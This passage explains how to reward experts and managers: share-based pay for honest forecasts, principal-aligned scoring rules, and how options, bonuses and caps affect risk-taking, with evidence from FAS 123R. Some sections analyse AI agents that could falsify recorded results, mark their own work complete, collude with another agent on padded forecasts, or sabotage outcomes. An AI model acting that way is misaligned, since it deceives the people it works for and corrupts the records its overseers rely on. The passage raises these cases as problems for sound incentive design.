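Another approach lets the adviser gain from its influence, but only when the principal gains too. The simplest equity-style reward is a fixed share of the value the principal obtains. An adviser paid 1% of the result expects 1.05 from the risky project and 1 from the safe one, so it recommends the risky one, as a risk-neutral firm would want. But a fixed share gives the adviser no reason to forecast well, because it earns the same whatever forecast it states.

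The principal can add some reward for forecasting, but Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that with a single expert, it can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected value. They also showed that every reward that does this amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result.

### Why only the average can be rewarded

In their model, the principal follows the expert's recommendation, then pays the expert according to the forecast and the observed outcome. The reward must never make the expert better off recommending a worse action or forecasting dishonestly. An honest expert must then expect the same pay for any two actions with the same expected value, as shown in the case against mixing value with accuracy.

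This rules out any reward for describing the risk correctly. Suppose the expert recommends the project worth 50 or 160 but reports that 50, 104, 106 and 160 are equally likely, which also averages 105. The false report describes a coin toss between the real gamble and a mild one worth 104 or 106. Let $V$ be the expected pay for honestly reporting any action that averages 105.

If the false report were true, it would earn $V$. This is the average of what the report earns when the real gamble is the truth and what it earns when the mild gamble is. An honest report would earn $V$ in either case, and lying must never pay better, so neither amount can exceed $V$. Since the two amounts average $V$, both must equal $V$. The expert therefore loses nothing by reporting only about half of the true variance.

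The same reasoning shows that the reward must be linear in the value obtained. For any report that averages 105, we can plot the expert's pay against the value the firm gets. If a gamble between two results averages 105, its expected pay is the height at 105 of the straight line joining their points. Every such gamble has to pay $V$ on average, so each line from a result below 105 to a result above it must pass through the same point, at height $V$. That is possible only if all the results lie on one straight line. The line can't slope downward, or the expert would gain by recommending worse actions.

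A report thus sets a number of shares, which is the slope of the line, and a price for them. The one exception is when the expert gives zero probability to something that then happens. The principal can impose any penalty in that case, since an honest expert would never incur it. But an expert who gave the same event a one-in-a-million chance would not face the penalty.

### Selling shares at rising prices

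To learn the expert's estimate, the principal offers shares one after another at rising prices. The expert buys until the next share costs more than it thinks a share will be worth, so the price at which it stops reveals its estimate. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's simplest example, the price of the next share equals the number already bought. An expert who thinks the chosen project is worth $r$ on average buys $r$ shares for a total of $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$. If the project turns out to be worth $y$, the reward is

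$$S = ry - \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 .$$

The expert can simply report $r$ instead of buying shares one at a time.

| Recommended project | Reported value | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 105 (honest) | 5,512.5 |
| Risky | 90 | 5,400 |
| Risky | 120 | 5,400 |
| Safe | 100 (honest) | 5,000 |
| Safe | 105 | 4,987.5 |

The expert does best by recommending the risky project and reporting 105. The expert's rewards are in points, and a firm paying in money could divide them all by 10,000 without changing how the options compare. The expert would then hold about 1% of the project.

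Luck affects the expert's reward here much more than the accuracy of its forecast does. An expert that overstates the value by 15 loses 112.5 points on average, while the difference between the project's good and bad results changes its reward by 11,550 points. Any price schedule works as long as prices never fall, so a principal that already knows roughly what the answer will be can choose one that strengthens the incentive. For example, it could give the expert one share and then sell ten more for each unit by which the price rises above 95. An honest expert would still hold 101 shares of the risky project, and luck would affect its reward about as much as before, but it would now lose 1,125 points on average if it overstated the value by 15.

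The share prices must not depend on which project the expert recommends, or the expert will recommend the one with the cheaper shares. The expert must also hold some shares whatever it reports. If the cheapest share cost 110, the expert would buy none in either project and wouldn't care which one the firm chose.

"Value" here means whatever the principal wants to maximise on average, which may not be money. The firm whose satisfaction grows with the square root of money can reward the expert with shares of that satisfaction. The safe project is then worth 10 and the risky one about 9.86. The expert expects 50 points from the safe project and 48.6 from the risky one, so it recommends the safe one.

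Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove a more general result in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. A principal can get an honest recommendation from a single expert exactly when a convex function can represent how the principal ranks the possible forecasts. A principal who maximises expected value meets this condition. One who most wants a 50–50 outcome, such as a security firm that wants unpredictable patrols, does not, because an honest expert's expected pay is always convex in the forecast and so can't peak in the middle.

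### The price of a sound recommendation

Under share pay, the principal can't also pay for an honest report of the variance or of the chance of disaster. Consider a project with a 99% chance of earning about 207 and a 1% chance of losing 10,000. It averages 105, the same as the original risky project, so the expert earns as much by recommending either one. The expert can describe the disaster as a one-in-a-million event, adjust the other figures to keep the average at 105, and still receive the same pay.

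If the principal fears the disaster more than its cost in money suggests, it can count the loss as 30,000. The project's average then falls to about −95, and the expert recommends something else. The recommendation now reflects the principal's fear, but the principal still doesn't learn the probability of disaster, which it may need to buy insurance or plan an evacuation.

A second expert can sometimes supply the missing forecast. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the principal follows the first expert's recommendation whenever there is one. It pays the first expert in proportion to the value obtained and pays the second the Brier score for forecasting the outcome. Because the second expert can't overrule the recommendation, it has no reason to make a good option look bad. But if the second expert were an agent that could affect the project, the Brier score would again reward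 it for making the result more predictable.

### Why several experts must not bet on failure

When several experts can each change the decision, the same limits apply to all of them, including a ban on selling the principal's shares short. A short seller sells shares it doesn't own and has to buy them back later, so it profits if their value falls. Ordinary markets rely on short sellers to correct prices that are too high.

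Suppose an expert has sold ten shares short at 105 points each and knows of a project worth 130 on average. It would lose an average of 250 points by recommending that project, but would earn 1,050 by recommending one that is certain to be worth nothing. An expert's holding must therefore never fall below zero, though a pessimistic expert may still buy fewer shares or sell shares it already holds.

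The ban also changes who gets paid. Someone who holds shares in a successful project earns money even if their evidence changed nobody's mind, whereas a prediction market that pays people for improving on the previous forecast pays nothing to someone who agrees with it. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the principal can't fix this by paying more for influential evidence. If two pieces of evidence lead an expert to expect the same value from the project, the expert's expected reward must be the same for both, even if only one changes the decision. The principal can instead set the size of each expert's holding in advance, according to how much it would pay to learn what that expert knows.

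These limits assume that the other experts' reports leave open any belief the expert in question might hold. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, since experts can usually rule out some absurd reports.

A share also makes an overruled expert's pay depend on someone else's plan. *Beyond Self-Resolution* proposes instead paying each adviser the value their own recommendation would have produced, whether or not the principal followed it. This requires the principal to see what every option would have been worth. A mayor choosing a venue can work that out after seeing the weather, but a firm that launches only one of two products can't see how the other would have done.

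### Forecasters who can act on the result

The theorem covers experts who influence the outcome only through their advice. Shi, Conitzer and Guo had already considered forecasters who can also act to change the outcome, in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009). They warn that a prediction market on terrorist attacks could encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release could encourage sabotage. They call a reward "principal-aligned" if it never encourages actions that harm the principal, and they characterise all proper scoring rules with this property.

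The product launch with a 90% chance of being on time, where secret sabotage raised the expected Brier score from 0.82 to 1, shows how such a reward can work. Suppose the firm adds a bonus of 2 points for an on-time launch. If the chance of success is $p$, an honest employee expects

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 2p = 1 + 2p^2 ,$$

which is 2.62 at 90%, while sabotage still earns 1. A bonus of 0.2 would be just enough for this launch, but a launch with only a 10% chance of being on time would need 1.8. A bonus of 2 is enough at every probability.

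Every person who could sabotage the launch needs such a stake, so ten employees would need ten bonuses. A market that pays only for improvements on the previous forecast can avoid this expense, because its total cost depends on the first and last forecasts and not on the number of contributors. Shi and colleagues prove that some extra cost is unavoidable. In the worst case, the ratio of a principal-aligned method's cost to an ordinary method's cost grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

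People may already have a stake in the result. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, model two employees who trade on whether their joint project will succeed and decide each week how hard to work. If hard work leaves them better or worse off outside the market, by an amount within a certain range, they report honestly and work as hard as they would without the market. If it leaves them neither better nor worse off, they may slack off and misreport. An AI agent trained on its forecasting score would resemble the employees in the second case unless its developer also rewarded the work.

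*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a software worker who helps forecast how long a task will take and then does it. An honest estimate of the average time must earn the best score, and finishing sooner must never lower the reward, whatever the forecast was. The share formula is one reward that meets both conditions, with value measured as the number of days left before a limit of, say, 20 days.

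Suppose the worker forecast ten days, which would leave ten days left, but can finish in six, which would leave 14. Finishing in six days earns 10 × 14 − 50 = 90 points, while dragging the job out to ten earns 50. Under squared error, dragging it out would remove the whole penalty. Forecasting six days honestly would have earned 98 points, so the worker also has a reason not to pad the estimate.

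Paying the worker for speed and the manager for accuracy would give them a reason to collude. They could agree on a long forecast, and the worker could then slow down to match it. Bacon and colleagues prevent this by also requiring that the pair's combined reward never rise when the task takes longer. An organisation that uses one AI agent as the planner and another as the worker would need the same safeguard.

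### Deciding what the result was worth

Giving the agent a share of the result only helps if the principal prefers one outcome to another. A commenter on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* imagines a forecaster who bribes the leading presidential candidate to drop out and then bets on the rival. Someone who wants an accurate election forecast, and should not favour either candidate, can't prevent this by giving the forecaster a share in one candidate's victory.

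Even a principal with clear preferences may struggle to put numbers on them. *Joint Scoring Rules* objects that share pay requires the principal to specify its utility function, which is often difficult in general settings. Errors in that function distort the agent's choices. For example, the firm might count only sales when failure of the risky project would also bring legal costs of 20. The project would then be worth 95 on average, but the agent would still expect 105 and recommend it. An agent that thinks up its own plans can also search for plans with costs the firm doesn't count.

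The principal doesn't have to write down a complete formula in advance, because it can judge what the result was worth once it arrives. That may be easier than comparing whole probability distributions, which zero-sum competition between forecasters requires. But *Joint Scoring Rules* also points out that an outcome may change what the principal values or its ability to report honestly. For example, an app might get a top rating from a user it has made dependent on it.

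An agent with tools could also falsify the recorded results. If it can add 10 to the recorded value of the risky project, it will report 115 and expect 6,612.5 points instead of 5,512.5, and its forecast will match the records. If only the safe project's records are easy to falsify, it can report 110 for that project and earn 6,050, more than the 5,512.5 it can expect from the better project. Rewarding results then leads the firm to the same wrong choice as rewarding accuracy. Giving the agent a smaller share wouldn't help, because it would reduce the rewards for honesty and for falsification in the same proportion.

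Bacon and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a worker can't report a task as finished before it is done. A software agent that could mark its own work as complete could forecast zero days, report success at once and earn 200 points, about twice what it would earn by working honestly. Paying the agent a share of the result therefore requires a measure of value that the agent can't change, and such a measure is harder to provide when the agent can do more.

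Finally, the proofs assume that the expert is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average reward. In the two-project example, the honest expert gains 11,287.5 points if the risky project succeeds and loses 262.5 if it fails, while the safe project earns it a certain 5,000. A risk-averse expert might choose the safe project even when it holds shares and the firm would prefer the risky one.

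## How shares, options and bonuses change appetite for risk

Company managers are usually risk-averse, even when they hold shares. Two people with identical shares in a firm can want it to choose different projects if only one of them also owns shares in many other firms.

### Why shareholders accept risks that managers avoid

Suppose an investor owns one share in each of a hundred firms, every firm faces the two-project choice, and each share ends up worth the same as its firm's project. If all the firms take the safe project, the investor gets 10,000. If they all take the risky one and their results are independent, she gets 10,500 on average, with about an 18% chance of getting less than 10,000 and a 3% chance of getting less than 9,500. Most risk-averse investors would accept those odds. Recessions and other shocks that hit every firm at once don't cancel out, so she should ignore only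 the risks specific to one firm.

A manager is in a different position because her salary, her reputation and much of her wealth depend on one firm, and she usually can't sell the shares and options she receives as pay until some years have passed. Suppose her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount. For her, a gamble between two equally likely results is worth the same as a sure amount equal to the square root of their product. If she owns one share and nothing else, the risky project is worth

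$$\sqrt{50 \times 160} \approx 89$$

to her, and she takes the safe 100. Giving her ten shares or a hundredth of a share wouldn't change her choice, because both sides of the comparison would grow or shrink together.

Wealth outside the firm does change her choice. With 200 in the bank, she would have 300 after the safe project and either 250 or 360 after the risky one. She values that gamble at exactly 300, so with any more savings she would take the risky project. The prospect of losing her job makes her more cautious. If she has no savings and a bad result would also cost her a job worth 30, the risky project is worth only about 57 to her.

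Chief executives will take too few risks unless they have some incentive to take more, according to the *Review of Finance* summary of *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, a 2017 paper by Dittmann, Yu and Zhang. Firms have often used options as that incentive.

### Two options with opposite effects

An option's effect depends heavily on its exercise price, the fixed price at which the holder can buy the share. The table shows what the manager receives from one share or one option if she has no other wealth.

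| Pay | Safe project | Risky project | Value of the risky project to her | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 100 | 50 or 160 | about 89 | Safe |
| Option at 100 | 0 | 0 or 60 | more than 0 | Risky |
| Option at 40 | 60 | 10 or 120 | about 35 | Safe |

With an option at 100, the safe project pays her nothing and the risky one pays either 0 or 60, so she prefers the risky one. The square-root rule can't rank the two because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but with a salary of just 1, she would value the risky project at about 8 and the safe one at 1. She would even take a gamble between 30 and 160, which pays her the same 0 or 60, although it averages only 95 and a risk-neutral firm would prefer the safe project.

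She is more cautious with an option at 40 than with a share. Before she would consider the risky project, its good result would have to be worth 400 if she held the option, compared with 200 if she held a share.

*Optimal Exercise Prices for Executive Stock Options* (Hall and Murphy, 2000) reports that firms grant virtually all executive options "at the money", with an exercise price equal to the share price on that day. But if the share price is 40 on that day and later rises to 100, the manager holds an option to buy at 40. As the share price rises further above the exercise price, the option behaves more like a share and the manager has more to lose, so an option that first encouraged risk-taking can come to discourage it. In a model by Neil Brisley, a manager who can't yet exercise such options may reject a risky project that would benefit shareholders.

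### Convexity and magnification

The economist Stephen Ross explained in 2004 why options can lead a manager to take either more risk or less. *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) summarises two of the effects he identified. The convexity effect makes risk more attractive, because the payoff bends at the exercise price and this limits the holder's losses. The magnification effect is that options make the manager's wealth more sensitive to the share price, so a risk-averse manager may choose safer projects.

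The option at 40 only magnifies percentage gains and losses. Both results of the risky project are above 40, so the bend in the payoff never matters, and she receives 40 less than a shareholder in every case. If the share falls from 100 to 50, a shareholder's wealth halves, but hers drops from 60 to 10. With the option at 100, the bend is at the value of the safe project, so she shares in the risky project's gain and escapes its loss.

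Between those prices, the two effects work against each other. Suppose the manager also earns a salary of 10, so she has some money even if her option is worthless. If the exercise price is 80, the safe project leaves her with 30 in total. The risky one leaves her with either 10 or 90, and that gamble is also worth 30 to her. She takes the risky project if the exercise price is higher than 80 and the safe one if it is lower.

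The number of options also affects her choice. Suppose the exercise price is 90 and she still has a salary of 10. With one option, she would have 20 after the safe project and 10 or 80 after the risky one, a gamble worth about 28 to her, so she takes the risk. With ten options, she would have 110 after the safe project and 10 or 710 after the risky one, a gamble worth only about 84 to her, so she plays safe. She switches at five options. More options make her more cautious because she has more to lose if the risky project fails, while her salary stays the same.

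Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, found the same pattern in a model where a risk-averse manager can keep adjusting the risk of the assets she controls. Giving her more options leads her to reduce volatility, or how widely the assets' value tends to swing. At times she takes less risk than she would with her own money. But as the assets' value approaches zero, the volatility she chooses grows without limit, because only a large gain could make the options worth anything. Under her best policy, the assets end up worth either far more than the exercise price or far less.

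Ross's third effect, translation, comes from the wealth that options add. *Swinging for the Fences* (Shue and Townsend, 2013) explains that this may make a manager more or less averse to risk, depending on her preferences. Under logarithmic utility, a richer person is less averse to a gamble of a given size, which is why 200 in savings was enough to change the manager's choice. A manager whose aversion to risk grew with wealth would become more cautious.

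In theory, therefore, options could increase or reduce a manager's risk-taking. A manager who can offset her exposure through other trades, or whose board watches her closely, may not respond to them at all. Shue and Townsend treat the question as empirical, and their estimates suggest that options increase risk-taking.

### Delta and vega

Researchers measure these incentives with two numbers. Delta is the change in a manager's wealth when the share price changes by one percent, and it determines the magnification effect. Vega is the change in her wealth when the share price becomes more volatile, and it determines the convexity effect. The next table shows both for pay with a market value of 100. It uses the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to price options, for one-year options on a share priced at 100 with a volatility of 30% a year, ignoring interest and dividends.

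| What 100 of pay buys | Delta | Vega, per percentage point of volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 share | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.7 options at 40 | 1.7 | almost 0 |
| 8.4 options at 100 | 4.7 | 3.3 |

Options with a strike price of 40 raise delta and leave vega near zero, so they should make a risk-averse manager more cautious. Options at the money raise both. In theory, more vega with the same delta can never lead to less risk-taking, so studies that relate vega to risk measure only how strong the convexity effect is. Shue and Townsend point out that a board can't usually change vega alone, because its practical choice is how many options to grant at the money, and that changes delta too.

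A vega from the Black–Scholes formula is also a poor guide to how an individual manager feels about risk. The formula gives an option's value to an investor who can trade freely, which the manager can't do. Billings, Moon and colleagues, in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?* (2020), cite a warning from the economist Katharina Lewellen that the formula can mislead when managers are risk-averse and have most of their wealth in one firm. They argue that when a manager's vega is large, much of the manager's wealth usually depends on how the firm does. Extra vega should then encourage risky investment up to a point, beyond which the wish to protect accumulated wealth could outweigh that incentive.

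### Floors, targets and caps

The payoff from an annual bonus changes slope at more points than the payoff from an option. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a typical plan, which pays no bonus below a floor, commonly 80% of the target. At the floor it pays a lump sum, and the bonus then rises steadily to a cap, commonly at 120% of the target. Suppose the target is 100 and the bonus is 5 at a result of 80, 10 at 100, and 15 at 120 or above.

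*On the Valuation and Incentive Effects of Executive Cash Bonus Contracts* (Martellini and Urošević, 2003) shows that the bonus is equivalent to a bundle of options. The manager holds a bet that pays 5 if the result reaches 80, plus a quarter of an ordinary option at 80, and she has given away a quarter of an option at 120. For example, at a result of 160 these are worth 5, 20 and −10, which add up to the capped bonus of 15. The first two parts reward risk when the result is below the floor, and the third penalises it near the cap.

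The next table shows what happens if she can take a fair gamble that either adds 30 to the result or subtracts 30 from it. In this example, she cares only about her average bonus, so any preference for or against risk comes from the shape of the plan.

| Result without the gamble | Bonus without it | Bonus with it | Average bonus with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, just below the floor | 0 | 0 or 11.25 | 5.6 |
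| 105, just above the target | 11.25 | 0 or 15 | 7.5 |
| 120, at the cap | 15 | 7.5 or 15 | 11.25 |

She gambles below the floor because she has no bonus to lose. She would gain just as much from a gamble between 5 and 105, which would cost the firm 20 on average. Just above the target, a gamble of 10 either way leaves her average bonus unchanged, but a gamble of 30 could take her below the floor if it fails and would hit the cap if it succeeds. A risk-averse manager would avoid both.

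The cap gives her a reason to delay profits as well as to avoid risk. If this year's profits are heading for 130, the last 10 earns her nothing, so she would do better to delay some sales or pay some of next year's expenses early. Jensen notes that this incentive is stronger when the firm bases next year's target on this year's result. A manager too far below the floor to reach it has a similar reason to push profits into the future, which makes a poor year's result even worse.

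In the two-project example, this bonus leads even a risk-neutral manager to choose the safe project, which earns her 10. The risky one earns her either 0 or 15, an average of 7.5. Without the cap, the bonus for a result of 160 would be 25, so the risky project would earn her 12.5 on average and she would choose it. *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers' Risk-Taking* (Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan, 2016) finds a similar effect in a model of bank pay. In that model, a tight enough cap reduces risk-taking, but lengthening the period for earning the bonus does not reduce it by itself.

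Raising the target can reverse her choice again. If the target is 150, with a floor at 120 and a cap at 180, the safe project earns her no bonus and the risky one gives her an even chance of a bonus of about 11.7, so she takes the risky one. She would be just as willing to take the gamble between 30 and 160, which loses the firm money.

Even below a threshold, a manager's appetite for risk can have a limit. Martellini and Urošević consider a fixed bonus that is paid if the share price is at or above a threshold at the end of the year. If the price starts above the threshold, a risk-neutral manager wants as little volatility as possible. If it starts below, she needs some volatility for the price to reach the threshold, but too much makes the price likely to end up very low, and the few enormous gains earn her nothing extra. For a price of 100 and a threshold of 110, their formula gives a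 best volatility for her of about 44% a year, ignoring interest. They conclude that a full bonus plan encourages substantial risk only when its threshold is distant or the gap between its lowest and highest payments is wide. Their model ties the bonus to the share price, but in a survey they cite, only five of 177 contracts at large US companies did so, and all five also used accounting measures.

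A manager can also reach a threshold by working harder. Campos-Mercade, Currarini and colleagues (2026), in *Performance thresholds, effort and risk-taking*, analyse people who choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. Suppose an hour of safe work produces 1 unit, and an hour of risky work produces either 1.5 or 0.75 with equal chance, with the same outcome for every hour. Being sure of reaching 80 units takes 80 hours of safe work or 107 of risky work, so a moderate threshold favours safety. Reaching 150 units takes 150 hours of safe work, but 100 hours of risky work give an even chance of reaching it. A demanding threshold therefore encourages people to take more risk instead of working longer. The same threshold can be moderate for a strong performer and demanding for a weak one, and in their experiment the two groups tended to respond in opposite ways.

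Many firms now attach thresholds to shares as well. A manager receives a performance-vesting share only if the firm meets a set goal. Shue and Townsend report that nearly 40% of equity awards had such conditions in 2008. Like an option, the share pays nothing below the threshold and more as performance rises above it, but at the threshold the manager gets a whole share and not just the gain above it. If the goal is a value of 110, the safe project pays her nothing and the risky one pays 0 or 160, so she chooses the risky one. If the goal is 100, the safe project pays her 100 for certain, and she has even more reason to choose it than a manager with an ordinary share.

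### Straight or curved pay

Jensen proposes replacing all these bends with pay that rises in a straight line with performance. Convex pay, which rises more steeply as performance improves, rewards fluctuation even if average performance stays the same. In one of Jensen's examples, a manager earns $12,000 for meeting the budget, $10,000 for reaching 80% of it and $20,000 for reaching 120%. Meeting the budget every year earns $12,000 a year, while alternating between 80% and 120% earns an average of $15,000. The manager therefore gains by shifting profits between years, even if doing so costs the firm money. Concave pay, which flattens out as performance rises, instead rewards managers for artificially smoothing results.

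A share is already straight-line pay, yet the manager with no other wealth still took the safe project. Straight-line pay removes the reward for manipulating results, but it doesn't make her less afraid of a loss. Dittmann, Yu and Zhang look for the best contract when shareholders want a risk-averse chief executive both to work hard and to take worthwhile risks. Their contract protects the executive from losses after bad outcomes, while pay curves upward for middling outcomes and flattens out for good ones. Fitted to data on 1,707 chief executives, their model explains actual contracts much better than a standard model that leaves out risk-taking. Jensen's objection would still apply to the curved parts of that contract, so the choice between straight-line and curved pay depends on whether timid managers or manipulated results are the greater risk to the firm.

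## What happened when firms changed shares and options

In theory, options can make a manager bolder or more cautious, so we need data to know which happens. Chief executives who hold more options tend to run riskier firms, but this is weak evidence that the options cause the risk.

A drug developer has many risky projects worth trying, so its board may grant its chief executive options to encourage trying them. The company may also pay in options because it is short of cash, and executives who enjoy risk may prefer to work there. Its share price would swing more than a water company's under any pay plan.

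Risk can also affect pay. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn found in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (2013) that boards cut both the delta and the vega of new pay soon after a firm becomes riskier. A researcher who compared firms then might find risky firms granting few options and conclude that options discourage risk. Early estimates of the effect of options on risk ranged from large to almost zero, according to Chicago Booth Review (2014).

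Economists therefore look for natural experiments, events that change some managers' pay or freedom to act for reasons unrelated to their firms' prospects.

### Raises that arrive on schedule

Shue and Townsend found such an event in how boards schedule pay. To avoid negotiating every year, many boards grant a chief executive options under a plan that usually lasts two years. A fixed-value plan grants options worth the same amount each year, and a fixed-number plan grants the same number of options each year.

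Under a fixed-value plan, the value of the grant tends to jump when a new plan starts. Executives can renegotiate early, perhaps because the firm's circumstances have changed, so Shue and Townsend predicted each start from the length of the previous plan instead of using the actual date. If an executive's plans began in 1990 and 1992, for example, they predicted that the next would begin in 1994. In the predicted years, the value of new options rose about 15% more than in other years, and the volatility of the firm's shares also rose more.

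Their second method uses the fact that an at-the-money option is worth more when the share price is higher. In one of their examples, an executive receives 28,128 options worth $1 million, and the share price then rises by 20%. The next grant under a fixed-number plan is again 28,128 options, now worth $1.2 million, while a fixed-value plan grants about 23,440 options, still worth $1 million. When share prices rise across a whole industry, only executives on fixed-number plans get this raise, which they did little to cause. Shue and Townsend compared how volatility then changed in the two groups.

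The two methods rest on different assumptions but gave similar results. A 10% larger grant of new options raised the volatility of the firm's shares by 2.8–4.2%. For a typical firm in the data, volatility would rise from 29% a year to about 30%.

Much of the rise in volatility came from borrowing, which makes share prices swing more even if the business stays the same. If a firm worth 100 owes 15, its shares are worth 85, and a loss of 10 costs shareholders about 12% of their money. If it owes 25, the same loss costs them about 13%. A 10% larger option grant raised a firm's debt by about 1.3%. Shue and Townsend attribute the extra volatility largely to borrowing, but they calculate that it explains only 45–46% of the rise. They found no clear change in investment, so the source of the rest is uncertain.

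New options affected executives three to five times as much when they made up a large part of the options the executives held. This fits the theory that more options can eventually make a manager cautious.

Gormley and colleagues object that this approach assumes boards choose the type and length of a plan without considering the consequences. The first method requires a weaker assumption, that boards don't set the length of one plan based on the risks they expect the firm to face when the next one begins. One of Shue and Townsend's checks also supports their interpretation. In predicted starting years when option pay didn't rise, volatility didn't rise significantly either. If some other two-year cycle, such as product launches, had caused the extra risk, volatility should have risen in those years too.

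The estimate is harder to reconcile with broader trends in pay and risk. Sinagl and Wang (2023), in *Recessions, Bank Distress & Managerial Incentives to Innovate*, cite figures showing that options grew from 19% of chief executives' pay at the largest US firms in 1992 to 49% in 2000. Yet Shue and Townsend report that volatility and debt at large public firms stayed roughly stable from 1992 to 2010. They infer that other influences must have offset the effect of options.

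### An accounting rule that made options costly to report

Before 2005, most US firms recorded the cost of an option as the gap between the share price and the exercise price on the day of the grant. That gap is zero for an option at the money, where the two prices are equal. For example, a one-year option to buy a share worth 100 at a price of 100, with a volatility of 30%, has a market value of about 12, but these firms would have recorded no cost for it.

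After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, investors complained that such accounts hid a real expense. In December 2004 the body that sets US accounting standards issued FAS 123R, which required firms to record options at an estimated market value. The rule took effect over the following year. Firms that kept granting options had to report lower profits, though the rule didn't change how options reward managers or how the government taxes them. The median firm cut the number of options it granted by 36%.

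That figure comes from earlier research cited in *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* (Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues, 2015). That paper used the rule to study how oil and gas producers protect themselves against price changes. *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) looked at investment, borrowing and firm risk more generally. *Managerial Risk-Taking Incentive and Firm Innovation* (Mao and Zhang, 2018) studied innovation, and *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* (Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang) studied which lines of business firms entered and left.

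| Study | What the researchers measured | What happened after firms cut options |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Investment, borrowing and firm risk | Little sign of less risk |
| Bakke and colleagues | Share of oil and gas production with price protection | Rose from about 23% to 50% |
| Mao and Zhang | Innovation | Fell |
| Carline and colleagues | Risk of the firm's lines of business | Fell by about a fifth |

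Hayes and colleagues found that options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. Firms replaced them with bonuses, long-term awards and shares that executives couldn't sell for some years. Vega therefore fell while delta changed little, which makes the rule a fairly direct test of the convexity effect. Firms facing the largest accounting charges cut options most, and the size of the cut was generally unrelated to how much a firm stood to gain from risk-taking. Hayes and colleagues infer that firms had granted options largely because they looked cheap. This is a persuasive explanation of why boards liked options, but options could still have encouraged risk even if that wasn't why boards granted them.

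Bakke and colleagues studied hedging, which managers can change quickly. An oil producer hedges by signing contracts that fix the price of future output, so a producer that hedges half its output knows in advance what price that half will fetch. They compared producers that had to start reporting the cost of options with producers that had granted no options or had already chosen to report their cost. In an earlier draft, Bakke and colleagues (2013) estimated a smaller increase in hedging, 13.6 percentage points. Both versions cover a small number of firms in one industry.

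In the earlier draft, Bakke and colleagues ran tests like those of Hayes and colleagues on their own sample of firms and got similar results. This suggests the disagreement comes from the methods rather than from something peculiar to oil producers. They point out that a firm can change its hedging overnight, whereas changes in debt and investment take much longer.

Hedging is about the most direct way for a manager to make results predictable, and the affected producers' cash flows became much steadier. The result shows that managers wanted more certainty when they held fewer options. It doesn't show that their firms did worse, because a fairly priced hedge costs shareholders little on average.

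The findings on innovation conflict. In the Fox School of Business' *Managing risk with reward*, Mao says that firms produced fewer and lower-quality patents after the rule. Carline and colleagues, describing the same study, say that spending on research didn't fall but its results became less risky. Sinagl and Wang report that Biggerstaff, Blank and Goldie used the same rule and concluded that options had no effect on innovation.

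FAS 123R is an imperfect experiment for all of these studies. Gormley and colleagues point out that firms had debated the rule for years and more than a hundred had begun reporting the cost of options voluntarily by 2002. The rule also applied to every firm at about the same time, so a simple comparison of before and after can't separate its effects from those of other changes in the economy.

Shue and Townsend add that firms gave managers more shares as they cut options. Many of these were performance-vesting shares, which resemble options. If those shares still encouraged risk, the studies' estimates would understate the effect of options on risk-taking. Ordinary shares might instead have made managers more cautious, and the estimates would then overstate the effect by counting that caution as a result of losing options.

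### Safer businesses with poorer prospects

Carline and colleagues argue that most studies were wrong to measure the volatility of a firm's shares. That volatility depends on the whole market, the firm's industry and what the firm discloses, as well as on its manager's choices. It is also an input to the formula for vega, so the two can rise together even if the manager does nothing.

They instead treated each firm as a portfolio of businesses. For example, a firm with 60% of its assets in software and 40% in packaging would get the volatility of a portfolio invested 60% in software-only companies and 40% in packaging-only companies. The manager can change this figure by opening, closing, expanding or shrinking lines of business.

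The study covers 1,327 US firms from 1999 to 2011, excluding 2005. It compares firms whose reported cost of options would be above the median with the rest. Relative to the other firms, the affected firms' business risk fell by 8.3 percentage points of annual volatility, about 20% of their earlier average. Both market-wide risk and risk specific to the firms' industries fell.

The new mix of businesses also had poorer growth prospects. Carline and colleagues measured these with Tobin's Q, the ratio of a business's market value to the accounting value of its assets. Q is high when investors expect growth. The average Q of the affected firms' lines of business fell by 12%.

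Managers made these changes while spending about the same on acquisitions, research and equipment, and the number of lines of business also stayed about the same. But affected firms opened new lines and closed old ones more often, were more likely to change their main business, and spent some of their cash reserves. Managers who simply wanted an easier life would probably not have done this. Risk fell by 10.5 points at firms that spent heavily on research and by 4.0 points at the others.

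Of the experiments with managers' pay, this one is closest to the case of an agent choosing a predictable option over a better one. But these managers acted more on their own dislike of risk because they had lost a reward for bearing it, not because anyone paid them for accurate forecasts.

The evidence that shareholders lost out is indirect. A low Q means investors expect little growth from an industry, but a firm can still make money by entering it at the right price. Some of the measured fall in risk could also come from changes across an industry. If software shares became less volatile relative to other shares after 2005, a software firm's measured risk would fall even if its manager changed nothing.

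Two checks count against that explanation. The gap in risk between affected and other firms did not change significantly before the rule and then shifted from 2006, and the results were similar when Carline and colleagues used only the years 2002 to 2008. They also dropped the cases in which managers received performance-vesting shares, and the results hardly changed. This answers part of Shue and Townsend's objection, though managers still received more ordinary shares as their options fell.

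### A sudden danger

Gormley and colleagues studied firms whose workers had already handled a chemical when scientists identified it as a carcinogen, so their study did not depend on the accounting rule. Such a firm suddenly faces possible lawsuits, higher insurance costs and new regulation. Two of the researchers had earlier estimated the typical potential liability at around 5% of a firm's assets, enough to raise the median probability of financial distress about thirtyfold.

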